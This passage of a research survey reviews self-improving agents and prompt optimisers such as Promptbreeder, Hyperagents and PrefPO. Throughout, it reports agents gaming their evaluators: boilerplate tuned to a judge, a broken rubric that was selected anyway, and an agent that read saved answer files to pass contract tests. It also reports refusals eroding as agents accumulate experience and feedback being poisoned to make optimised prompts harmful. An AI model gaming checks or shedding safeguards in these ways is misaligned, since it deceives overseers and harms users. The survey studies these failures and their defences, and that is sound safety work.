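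Fernandes and colleagues tested that rule by switching it off, so that every rewritten prompt replaced the old one. The search still found good prompts but often lost them through later changes. The improver's history also marked every past edit as accepted, so it had no examples of failed edits.

Even the plain condition relied on more hand-written knowledge than appeared in its prompt. The models that analysed the games and rewrote the prompts received a description of the game's physics, the format of its observations and the limits on movement. The researchers withheld this description from the playing agent, so it could get that knowledge only through rewritten prompts. The technical manuals were a similar source of hand-written knowledge in GEPA's work on AMD processors.

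The study used one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, and one game environment. It also reports the best of several search settings, which makes the results after search look better. The plain prompts fell short of the guided prompts even with this advantage, which makes the comparison more convincing.

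## Agents that rewrite the instructions for their own improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its own code, but not the prompt template used to diagnose its failures. Most self-improving agents likewise follow instructions for improvement that their developers wrote and that the agent cannot change. A few systems let the agent edit those instructions too.

### The case against a fixed procedure

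People design an improvement procedure for the tasks they have in mind, so it can fail when the tasks change. The DGM's diagnosis template contains instructions to write a plan for improving coding ability, with slots for a GitHub issue and a code patch. If the agent's job were to grade essays, there would be nothing to put in either slot, and the plan would be for improving coding instead of grading.

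An agent can also outgrow its improvement procedure. The calendar agent's meta-prompt has the improver look for a common cause behind failed runs. This works while the agent fails on eight reports out of 20. If it fails on only one in 200, few failures will have a common cause, and the improver would do better to look for harder reports or reduce the resources each repair takes. The meta-prompt doesn't provide for either.

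In psychology, metacognition is the ability to monitor and direct one's own learning. In most self-improving agents, metacognition is extrinsic, because people decide in advance what the agent learns from, when it reflects and how it judges a change. An agent with intrinsic metacognitive learning would make these decisions itself. It would assess its own abilities, plan what to learn next, and change how it learns if the results were poor.

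This argument shows that a fixed procedure has limits, but not that today's agents have reached them. In the DGM experiments, the score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points even when the unimproved starting agent wrote every change. Letting an agent edit its improver also carries the risk that bad edits will take longer to detect. A bad edit to a task prompt lowers the next test score, but the effect of a bad edit to the improver appears only later, in the quality of the changes it makes.

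A second improver can revise the first, but people still have to write the second, which stays fixed. Adding another level on top leads to the same problem. One response is to make the top level so simple that little depends on it. Another is to have the improver edit itself, so that no separate top level is needed.

### Promptbreeder: evolving the prompts that change prompts

Promptbreeder, an early system from Google DeepMind, took the first approach. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolve two kinds of text together. Task prompts help a model answer questions, and mutation prompts, which are short meta-prompts, tell the model how to vary a task prompt. If P is a task prompt, M a mutation prompt and H a "hyper-mutation" prompt, then

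P′ = LLM(M + P) and M′ = LLM(H + M)

where the plus sign joins two texts. H is a single fixed sentence, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", so the hand-written top level is seven words long.

For the lower levels, the researchers supplied much more starting material: a description of each problem, more than 50 mutation prompts and 39 "thinking styles". The mutation prompts include requests to make the instruction more fun and to explain it as a good teacher would to a child. The thinking styles include "Let's think step by step" and advice to break a problem into smaller parts. To create a starting task prompt, the system joins a random mutation prompt, a random thinking style and the problem description, and the model continues the text. For school mathematics, one result was "Draw a diagram representing the problem."

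The population contains 50 units. Each usually has one mutation prompt and two task prompts, which the model uses one after the other. The system picks two units at random, scores their task prompts on 100 random training questions, and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A mutation prompt has no score of its own. It survives if the task prompts in its unit keep winning, so the system does not need a separate search to measure how good each mutation prompt is.

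At each replacement, the system randomly chooses one of nine ways to make a change. Two produce a new mutation prompt and apply it immediately. Another gives the model worked solutions that reached the right answer and asks it to guess the instruction that produced them. Fernando and colleagues call this Lamarckian mutation, after the biologist who believed that organisms pass on traits acquired during life.

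Some of Promptbreeder's other changes start from a list of existing prompts. The list leaves out the prompts' scores because, in preliminary tests, the model seemed unable to interpret them and copied entries. OPRO's meta-prompt, by contrast, includes scores and relies on them. One of Promptbreeder's lists runs from worst to best under a heading that gives the opposite order. This false heading made the new prompts more varied, because the model otherwise stayed too close to the last entry.

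### What Promptbreeder's rewriting contributed

With PaLM 2-L answering the questions, Promptbreeder's best prompt for GSM8K scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO's best prompt and 60.5% for a well-known hand-written prompt that has the model plan before solving. Promptbreeder's prompt was the single word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. For a set of addition and subtraction problems, the second of its two winning prompts was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." These prompts contain no guidance on arithmetic, so the search probably exploited quirks of one model.

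On a hate speech task, evolved prompts with definitions and criteria scored 89%, compared with 80% for the hand-written prompt. The hand-written prompt was only the problem description, "Determine whether a text contains hate speech", so a person with the same examples could probably have improved on it.

In a further test on hate speech, Fernando and colleagues replaced the description with "Solve the Problem" and removed parts of the system. The table starts with the most reduced version and restores one part at a time.

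| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Guesses instructions from correct solutions, other tested parts removed | 68.7% |
| Also rewrites mutation prompts during the run | 70.4% |
| Also starts from varied mutation prompts | 73.7% |
| Full system, which also starts from varied task prompts | 81.6% |
| Full system without guessing instructions from solutions | 64.6% |

Rewriting the mutation prompts added 1.7 points. The two steps that drew on the researchers' lists added 3.3 and 7.9 points. Guessing the instruction from solutions added the most, 17 points, which makes sense because "Solve the Problem" gives no hint of what the task is. In smaller runs on mathematics problems, the varied starting prompts were again the most useful part. On GSM8K, drawing mutation prompts at random from the list made results worse.

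The paper does not report how much the hate speech scores vary between runs, so the 1.7-point difference could be due to chance. The ablation, which used a 2023 model, mainly shows that an agent can appear to improve its own improvement process even when most of the benefit comes from its starting materials.

Promptbreeder could not change the order in which it applied its prompts or the way it scored them. When Fernando and colleagues fed a model's output back to it with no other context, the process drifted off the subject or got stuck. They found that fixed text can prevent this, so one of Promptbreeder's nine ways of changing prompts ignores every evolved prompt and generates a new hint from the original problem description.

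### Hyperagents: an improver inside the program it edits

Promptbreeder rewrites short texts, while the system in *Hyperagents* can rewrite a whole program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call this program a hyperagent. It is written in Python and contains both a task agent that does the work and an improver that changes agents, so the improver can also edit itself.

The motivation for rewriting these instructions is that the DGM implicitly assumes an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at changing itself. This holds for coding, since the agent changes itself by writing code, but not for most other work. Learning to write better poetry, for example, doesn't teach an agent to find faults in its own program.

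In the starting hyperagent, the task agent made one call to a language model and returned the answer. The improver had a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and a one-line meta-prompt:

```
Modify any part of the codebase at '{repo_path}'.
```

The prompt's only slot held the location of the program. The improver's code also received the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but the prompt did not mention either.

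The rest of the system, called DGM-H, follows the DGM, including its archive of earlier versions. Its formula for choosing which agent to change next differs only in replacing the fixed value of 0.5 with the average score of the three best agents so far. When that average is 0.7, an agent that scores 0.5 and has no children gets a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.5 under the old formula. The search therefore concentrates on agents near the current best as scores rise.

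### Paper review and robot rewards

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested DGM-H on two tasks in the same search. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns by trial and error. During the search, the goal was for the robot to walk forwards. The final test used a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible.

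The researchers compared DGM-H with two forms of the DGM. One used the original diagnosis template, which was written for coding, and the other used a version they customised by hand. In that version, they replaced the slots for the GitHub issue, patch and hidden tests with slots for a task description and a report of results, added the task agent's code, and changed "coding ability" to cover the task as well. They kept the five-part reply almost the same.

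Each system ran five times for 100 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made all the changes to the agents and wrote the reward functions, and GPT-4o reviewed the papers. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks, with the published 95% confidence intervals in brackets. With only five runs, each interval extends from the worst run to the best.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
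| DGM, original coding template | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM, template customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H, improver cannot change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The second and third rows show how much a hand-written template can matter. The same search with the same models went from complete failure to a useful result after a person changed some slots and a few phrases in the template. This is also direct evidence that a fixed procedure can fail when the task changes.

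DGM-H reached a similar level without anyone customising its instructions. It also beat a hand-written paper reviewer from an earlier project, which scored 0.630. On the robot task, a simple reward for height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The customised DGM had the same median score, and its agents often got no further than standing. DGM-H's agents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump.

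In a separate search on the Polyglot programming exercises, DGM-H raised the score on the full benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267, while the original DGM had raised it from 0.142 to 0.307. Self-rewriting therefore brought no visible advantage on the kind of task people had designed the DGM's template for, although DGM-H came close to the DGM's final score without that template.

### How strong the evidence is

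DGM-H's lead over the hand-customised DGM is not statistically significant on either task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the runs of two systems and ranks the differences. Five pairs have only 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of wins and losses, so if one system wins all five, the exact p-value is 1/32 (about 0.03) for a one-sided test and 1/16 (about 0.06) for a two-sided test. If it loses even one pair, the one-sided value also rises above 0.05. Five runs are therefore enough to detect only a very consistent difference, and the result doesn't establish whether self-rewriting is better than a good hand-written template, equal to it or slightly worse.

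The paper review score also exaggerates how much the agent learned about reviewing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format. An agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, so guessing in the correct format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.710 may come from learning to reply with "accept" or "reject", which a person could have specified in one sentence. The conference decisions are also public, and the study did not check whether GPT-4o had memorised some of them.

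The unchangeable improver in the table kept its one-line instruction for 100 rounds and usually failed to fix even the output format. Its prompt did not tell it to read the test results, so it often changed code blindly. The comparison shows that an improver with such poor instructions benefits from being able to change them. It doesn't show how a fixed but sensible general instruction, such as "read the failed runs before you edit anything", would have done. The hand-customised DGM is the closest to that baseline, and it did nearly as well as DGM-H.

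The combined search also penalized early failures heavily. Each new agent was first tested on a few tasks of each kind. If it failed all the initial tasks of either kind, the system gave it zero for every task it had not yet attempted, including those of the other kind. Badly formatted answers about papers could therefore end the trial of an agent that was making progress with robots.

### What the improver changed about itself

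One of the improver's first useful changes was to read the test results. It wrote a function that collects recent results, calculates a success rate and lists errors. It then added a slot for this summary to its own meta-prompt, with an instruction to use the summary to look for weaknesses. The DGM's hand-written template also shows the model results before asking for a change, so the system reinvented part of a human design.

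It also began to plan around the number of rounds left. When more than five remain, the rewritten instructions recommend fundamental changes to the agent's reasoning or structure; when three to five remain, refining what works; and when two or fewer remain, only safe corrections. Nobody had asked for this rule, though the researchers had supplied the number of rounds left.

In another change, the improver gave itself a memory file that lasts between rounds. In one run, version 55 of the agent judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, accepting only a quarter of them. Version 64 was more balanced, with 61% accuracy. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The improver recorded in the file that an earlier edit had overcorrected, and planned to combine the strictness of version 55 with the balance of version 64. It also wrote code to detect when one verdict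 dominates.

These examples show plausible ways the improver got better, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose them from long logs. To test whether the improver had learned anything general, they had to move it to a new task.

### The transfer test

The new task was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent assigns 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots. They looked for hyperagents whose descendants improved quickly, using the measure

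G(i) = (1/|D(i)|) Σ_{j ∈ D(i)} (α_j − α_i) × 0.6^{dist(i, j)}

Here D(i) is the set of agent i's descendants, α is an agent's score, and dist(i, j) is the number of generations between i and j. An improvement in a child is weighted at 60% and one in a grandchild at 36%, because later gains depend less on the original agent.

The test itself measures "improvement at k", or imp@k. An improver M starts with a task agent A and produces up to k new agents, with M held fixed throughout:

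imp@k(M, A) = S(A*) − S(A)

where S is the score on held-out tasks and A* is the new agent with the best validation score. Fixing M matters because it separates what the improver learned earlier from anything it might learn during the test. The table shows the result of each run after 50 rounds.

| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 in five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
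| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Every run with a transferred improver gained at least 0.54, and only one run without it came close. Agents transferred in the same way from the hand-customised DGM had a median gain of 0.0. This is the paper's best evidence that the improver learned a skill not tied to papers or robots.

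The size of the gain is again hard to interpret, because the starting agents scored 0.0 as a result of their output format. According to one evolved grading prompt, the most common grades each made up about 35% of the total, so an agent that always gave full marks in the right format might be right about a third of the time. Noticing and fixing a format error is a transferable but modest skill, and it could account for around half of the gain.

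Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran the full system on the grading task for 200 rounds, letting the improver keep changing. It reached 0.640 when it started from a transferred hyperagent and 0.610 when it started from scratch, but the difference is not significant. The transferred improver had reached about the same level in 50 rounds without changing. Experience from other tasks therefore seems to save time, but there is little sign that it raises the final score.

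A hand-written grader called ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 on the same test, higher than either of these searches. The team then used it as the starting task agent, together with a transferred improver. After 200 rounds the score was 0.700, only three more correct grades out of 100. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader recognised more partly correct solutions and slightly fewer fully correct ones. The best grader in the study therefore began as a carefully written human prompt, which the system then revised.

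### What stayed fixed

Making the improver editable moves the fixed boundary outwards but does not remove it. DGM-H could change the prompts, tools, memory and control flow of both its parts. It could not change:

- the evaluator and the task data
- the weights of the underlying models
- the number of rounds and the time limit for each one
- the rule for choosing which agent to change next

The researchers fixed the evaluator partly for safety. Even so, an agent can still learn to exploit weaknesses in the training tasks.

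In a side experiment, they let the system edit the rule for choosing which agent to change. It started with random choice and within a few rounds had replaced this with versions of a well-known method from statistics, which adds a bonus to agents that have had few chances:

bonus = c × √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1))

Here N is the total number of children, n is the number of this agent's children and c is a weight. Averaged over the paper and robot tasks, the final scores were 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written one. None of these differences is significant, and replacing the human rule brought no measurable gain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the system's versions of the rule became too complicated and too sensitive to their settings.

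They also report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks never change. The experiments do not control for the amount of computation used. Each round is one chance to create a new agent, and an evolved agent may make more model calls per round than a simple one. A 100-round search on the paper and robot tasks used roughly 84 million tokens, including 33 million for making the changes. The researchers do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up, which remains their long-term aim.

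### A prompt optimiser with its own memory

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University (Hu, July 2026), tested whether a prompt optimiser can itself learn from one task to the next, and the results were less favourable. The agents attempted each task only once. This is closer to many real jobs, in which an action such as sending a payment has lasting effects and the agent cannot try again.

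Hu built on ACE, the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) that improves an agent by adding to its context. As the agent works, an optimiser collects lessons in a growing text called a playbook. Hu tested two variants in which the optimiser also kept information for its own use between tasks. In one variant, the optimiser first built up this information by retrying tasks offline.

The tests used AppWorld, whose related tasks repeatedly use the same simulated apps, so an agent has many chances to reuse what it has learned. Even so, neither variant reliably beat the version of ACE it was based on. With a smaller model, the optimiser that kept its own information produced a much larger playbook and worse results. Hu suggests that adding text without pruning it may be harmful.

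This is compatible with the results for DGM-H because the two experiments differ. DGM-H could test each new version on the same training tasks and return to any earlier version in its archive, while Hu's optimiser processed each task once. DGM-H could also rewrite the improver's code, while Hu's variants added stored information to a largely unchanged method.

The starting points may matter most. DGM-H began with one vague line, which left much to improve. ACE was already a carefully designed method that did well on AppWorld. Skill∞ lies between the two, since revising its long hand-written meta-skill added 4.8 points to the score. These results suggest that an agent gains less from rewriting its improvement instructions when people have already written good ones, much as optimisers improve tuned prompts less than one-line seeds. Three systems with different models and tasks are too few to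 establish this pattern.

### When a failure teaches the wrong lesson

Hu then tried ordinary ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark whose tasks require many different tools and have less in common. Agents that adapted did not consistently outperform those that didn't. Hu could not tell why from the experiment, and so built an automated procedure for examining failures. It compares an agent's actions against the benchmark's internal files and requires evidence for each fault it reports.

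Hu applied the procedure to 74 Toolathlon tasks, selected because agents often failed them. It found a problem with the benchmark in all 74 and a mistake by the agent in only 35. Because of how the tasks were selected, these figures don't show how common faults are in Toolathlon as a whole. They also come from an automated audit, which can make mistakes.

An improver that studies a failure caused by a wrong test may learn a false lesson. GEPA-Curator can skip such tasks, but it relies on seeing several attempts at the same task. An agent that attempts each task only once has a single trace to judge from. A false lesson could do more harm if the agent also rewrites its improver, because a lesson stored there can influence every later change.

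## What generated templates contain and how people check them

When an agent learns by editing its instructions, a false lesson is written in words that a person can read, which makes it much easier to find than one stored in a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists the practical advantages of text: people can inspect it, compare versions and go back to an earlier one. But reading a prompt doesn't always reveal its effects, because one new line can change an agent's behaviour a lot and a long addition may change almost nothing. A high score also doesn't show that the instructions are true, or that they are what the developer wanted.

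### What optimisers learn from feedback

ProTeGi and TextGrad treat a model's criticism of a prompt as a "textual gradient". *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how far the comparison holds. In ordinary training, training a model on wrong answers makes it give wrong answers, and too many passes over a few examples make it memorise them. If criticism worked like a gradient, prompt searches should fail in the same ways.

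The team ran prompt searches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, which consists of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. Replacing the correct training answers with wrong ones caused no significant drop in test accuracy on any of them. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy only on Web of Lies. Searches that ran ten times longer did not overfit, and even when they used wrong answers, the resulting prompts did not teach the model to give wrong answers. On the science and arithmetic questions, asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples raised accuracy.

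Melcer and colleagues think this happens because these searches mostly pick up general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer within the length limit. A model can write such advice whether or not the answers it sees are right. The study used one model, and its results varied a lot between runs. Searches with a validation step ran only five times each, enough to detect only very large effects. Optimisers can also memorise, as GEPA apparently did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

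### A false instruction that raised accuracy

Each Web of Lies puzzle asks whether three people are telling the truth, and the answer for each person is yes, no or unknown. "Unknown" is occasionally correct, but the model is usually wrong when it gives that answer. One of the most successful prompts in the study by Melcer and colleagues falsely told the model that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The researchers tested the prompt's eight sections by removing each in turn and by using each alone, and found that only the section with the false claim mattered for accuracy.

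They traced the claim to its origin. In this search, a second model graded the answers without seeing the correct ones. The agent had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle, and the grader replied that all three were telling the truth, although the puzzle leaves one of them undecided. The improver turned this mistaken criticism into a general rule.

When the feedback contained the correct answers, the improver had to allow for cases where "unknown" was right, so it usually wrote a milder instruction to try several approaches before giving up. This instruction was more accurate, but the model often followed it only partly, stopping early and answering "unknown" again.

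An invented example shows how the false rule can produce fewer errors than the milder instruction. Suppose a test asks about 100 people, and the answer can't be determined for five of them. Under the milder instruction, the model answers "unknown" 25 times and is wrong on 20 of them. Under the false rule, it gets the five undecidable cases wrong, but if it answers 15 of the other 20 correctly, it makes only 10 errors on the same 25 cases.

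The advantage lasts only while undecidable cases are rare. If they made up half the questions, the same prompt would produce confident false answers. A reviewer who knew the puzzles would probably delete the claim as untrue, lowering the score.

### Prompts fitted to the evaluator

Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes several months of running prompt searches in production, mostly for checking contracts and other legal documents. In one task, an agent flagged faulty clauses and explained what was wrong, and a judge model compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain terms, so the optimiser had the agent start every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

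Another search tuned a judge prompt for grading code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained grades. The harness silently entered a 3 for each missing grade. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the old judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt. Anyone reading the prompt could have seen that the rubric was missing, but the problem was not visible in the score.

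Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, looked for this kind of gaming in 148 writing requests with checkable conditions. TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" in one request, and elsewhere it banned words that the original request allowed. A model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for what the team calls prompt hacking, compared with 37% for the team's own method, PrefPO. PrefPO has a model compare two outputs without seeing their prompts, then rewrites the prompt behind the less preferred output.

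These percentages are rough, because the judge also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, and 65 sentences would satisfy a user who wanted at least 50. The difference in length is clearer. TextGrad's prompts averaged almost 15 times the length of the originals and PrefPO's less than five times, which matters if a person has to read them.

### Reading an exploit in the prompt

When an optimiser exploits a flawed score, the prompt it produces may describe how. Biddulph and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (updated June 2026), using three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, simulated users asked about dubious beliefs, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI and correcting those who were sceptical of it.

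GEPA's prompt for this task explicitly instructed the model to check the user's history for signs of trust or scepticism, then confirm the belief or debunk it. In their written reasoning, models trained on the task by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned sorting users by trust. Across all three tasks, most GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation also described it, and they did so more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. After a model deleted those descriptions from the prompts, the flawed reward generally fell and performance on the intended goal rose.

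The researchers picked exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, which favoured prompts in this comparison. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so some strategies may be hard to put into words.

Reading a generated prompt also reveals only what the search added. In an early version of a word game, the model was supposed to criticise its own answers for a grader to read. The model often skipped the criticism even before optimisation, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to skip it.

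Some harmless-looking text also preserved part of the exploit. After the main description was gone, a leftover list of suggested jargon, including "Quantum" and "Surveillance", still tended to make the model support users' false beliefs. Promptbreeder's one-word prompt for school mathematics is an extreme case of readable text that nobody can interpret.

### Safety that weakens with experience

An agent can become less safe even when nobody rewards unsafe behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent collect lessons from three rounds of ordinary software problems. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with the lessons in its context, although its weights had not changed.

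The team also optimised an agent's workflow on harmless programming exercises. The resulting workflow was to write three solutions independently, then have a model combine them into one answer. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to this, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step tended to prefer the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

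*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that learned only from harmless tasks. Every model then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. To rule out prompt length as the cause, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART, a set of web tasks.

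| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the change. Memories of successful tasks describe how to complete a task but never when to refuse one, so they make the agent more likely to act. However, part of the effect came from the agent becoming more competent. On a benchmark of household tasks, the stored experience had mainly fixed the agent's output format in 18% to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

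Agents can also learn bad behaviour from user ratings. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed.

Written warnings helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), it remains an open question whether a loop without any human input can stay safe over repeated cycles.

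### Corrupted feedback

Melcer and colleagues found that wrong answers did little damage, but they badly harmed one of Wahi's searches. Software that imported human reviews marked some faulty contracts as acceptable. When the agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The results may differ because the wrong answers in Melcer and colleagues' puzzles and arithmetic were random and contained no rule to learn, while the import error always ran in the same direction, so the optimiser could turn it into a rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because the wrong answers to the science questions did follow a pattern (always the option after the correct one) and still caused no significant drop in accuracy.

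Someone could also corrupt the feedback deliberately. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, ran TextGrad with GPT-4.1 on a stream of harmful requests and measured how many new harmful requests succeeded afterwards. With an unaltered helpfulness score, the success rate did not rise, because the optimiser responded to the requests by writing safer instructions. When the researchers secretly substituted a score that rewarded harm, the success rate rose by 48 percentage points from 7%.

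A genuine score can also cause harm. Replacing a helpfulness score with a correctness score raised the success rate by 18 points, probably because the helpfulness score had partly rewarded safe behaviour. These figures use the worst prompt found in 50 steps, so they describe the risk of stopping at a bad moment, not the average outcome.

Fake ratings placed inside users' messages raised the success rate by 23 points, so an attacker doesn't need access to the score itself. Clearly marking which text came from users cut the increase to 7 points without making the agent less helpful.

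### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The first defence is to prevent the agent from accessing whatever scores it, as Hyperagents did. In Wahi's early runs, agents with file access found saved results containing the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract tests. The same skill passed 68.1% of them in a clean environment without file access.

One test exposed the cheating by accident. It required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, so an agent could pass only by copying the answer. Wahi now includes such impossible tests on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation.

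Isolation does not stop an optimiser from learning a judge's preferences through its scores, as the contract example shows. Improving the judge is also difficult. Wahi's team revised the code-grading judge's rubric over four rounds, but the judge's agreement with the reference grades did not improve. Having the judge give its reasons before its grade raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, or five more code collections out of 54. A model had supplied most of the reference grades, so this is only indirect evidence of agreement with people.

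### Reviewing and retesting each change

In Wahi's current system, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit and a third reviews it. None of them can apply the edit. Simple code checks each edit first, for example for instructions to read files, and the reviewer cannot overrule it. The system keeps edit p to prompt S only if

M(p) = T(p) = 1 and R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

M is 1 if the edit passes the code checks, T is 1 if the reviewer approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases, measured with and without the edit. This rule, unlike the one in Self-Harness, accepts an edit that changes nothing. Wahi recorded 13 rejections over about 50 rounds.

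| Reason for rejection | Edits |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible test | 1 |

The reviewer had approved all six edits in the first row, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. A model that only reads an edit evidently can't predict how the agent will behave with it, so retesting is essential. The figure of 13 rejections also overstates the success of the automatic checks, because Wahi reports elsewhere that a person discovered the placeholder prompt after the system had selected it.

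Held-out cases provided weaker evidence. On the largest set of tests, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this a real sign of generalisation, but the held-out gain amounts to only two more cases passed. The whole account is also based on single runs of one author's production systems, using one family of models.

Melcer and colleagues tested how much validation helps on the Web of Lies task. Accepting a new prompt only if it beat the old one did not significantly improve accuracy when the improver wrote one candidate at a time, but it did when there were five candidates to choose from. In that setting, validation helped mainly by finding good prompts, and less by rejecting bad ones.

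A regression test, which checks that old abilities still work, protects only the behaviour it covers. None of the agents that lost their caution in Shao and colleagues' experiments had to pass a safety test before keeping a change. The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests to the tests and reject any edit that makes the agent refuse fewer of them. Including some harmless requests as well would help catch an agent that refuses too much.

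Reviewing skills specifically for safety has greatly reduced measured harm. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful tasks with ordinary ones and let agents save skills from both. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the skills caused harm in a later session with only harmless requests. The team then added a model that reviews each skill when the agent writes it, removes unsafe steps and ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches for one. Harm in the later session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%.

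The first version of this review also removed some useful steps, so the agent completed less of its ordinary work in the later session. A second version, which tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks, largely avoided this problem. Both results come from one agent, OpenClaw. Skill∞'s reviewer is similarly independent, but it looks for skills that agents cannot use rather than unsafe ones.

A reviewer can also give advice without blocking anything. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a supervisor model studies an agent's past behaviour and adds comments to the agent's prompt about problems such as safety risks. The agent has instructions to read the comments and correct itself, but it may not follow them, as with any instructions.

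### Human review

A person caught Wahi's placeholder prompt, and AskALCF's staff decide on every change to their working system. There is little evidence on how reliably people spot less obvious faults. Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers to rate optimised prompts for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance. On average the raters preferred PrefPO's prompts to TextGrad's, but they agreed very little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Only a model, not the raters, checked for prompt hacking.

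Shorter prompts would be easier to review. Biddulph and colleagues automatically removed instructions that did not contribute to the reward, which made the remaining strategy clearer. When Singhal and colleagues told PrefPO to change as little as possible, its prompts were about twice as long as the originals instead of nearly five times as long. With this instruction, 75.7% of requests passed in all 20 test runs, compared with 82.4% for ordinary PrefPO, though the difference could be due to chance.

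### Errors in hand-written text

People also make mistakes, so hand-written instructions are not a safe standard to return to. The expert in *The Prompt Report* defined entrapment too narrowly, a mistake that clinical specialists would have recognised. People also wrote the software that mislabelled Wahi's contracts and the test that nobody could pass honestly.

The optimiser's written instructions allowed up to four edits and three new examples at a time, but the code rejected anything over two edits or one new example. The optimiser could therefore follow its instructions and still fail the check, which accounts for two of the 13 rejections.

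People also often keep poor records of their changes, so the reason for a line in a hand-written prompt may exist only in its author's memory. Singhal and colleagues cite a study in which developers did not document 78% of their prompt changes. An automatic search can save every version with its score and the criticism that led to it. Melcer and colleagues used such a record to trace the false claim about logic puzzles to a single grader's comment.
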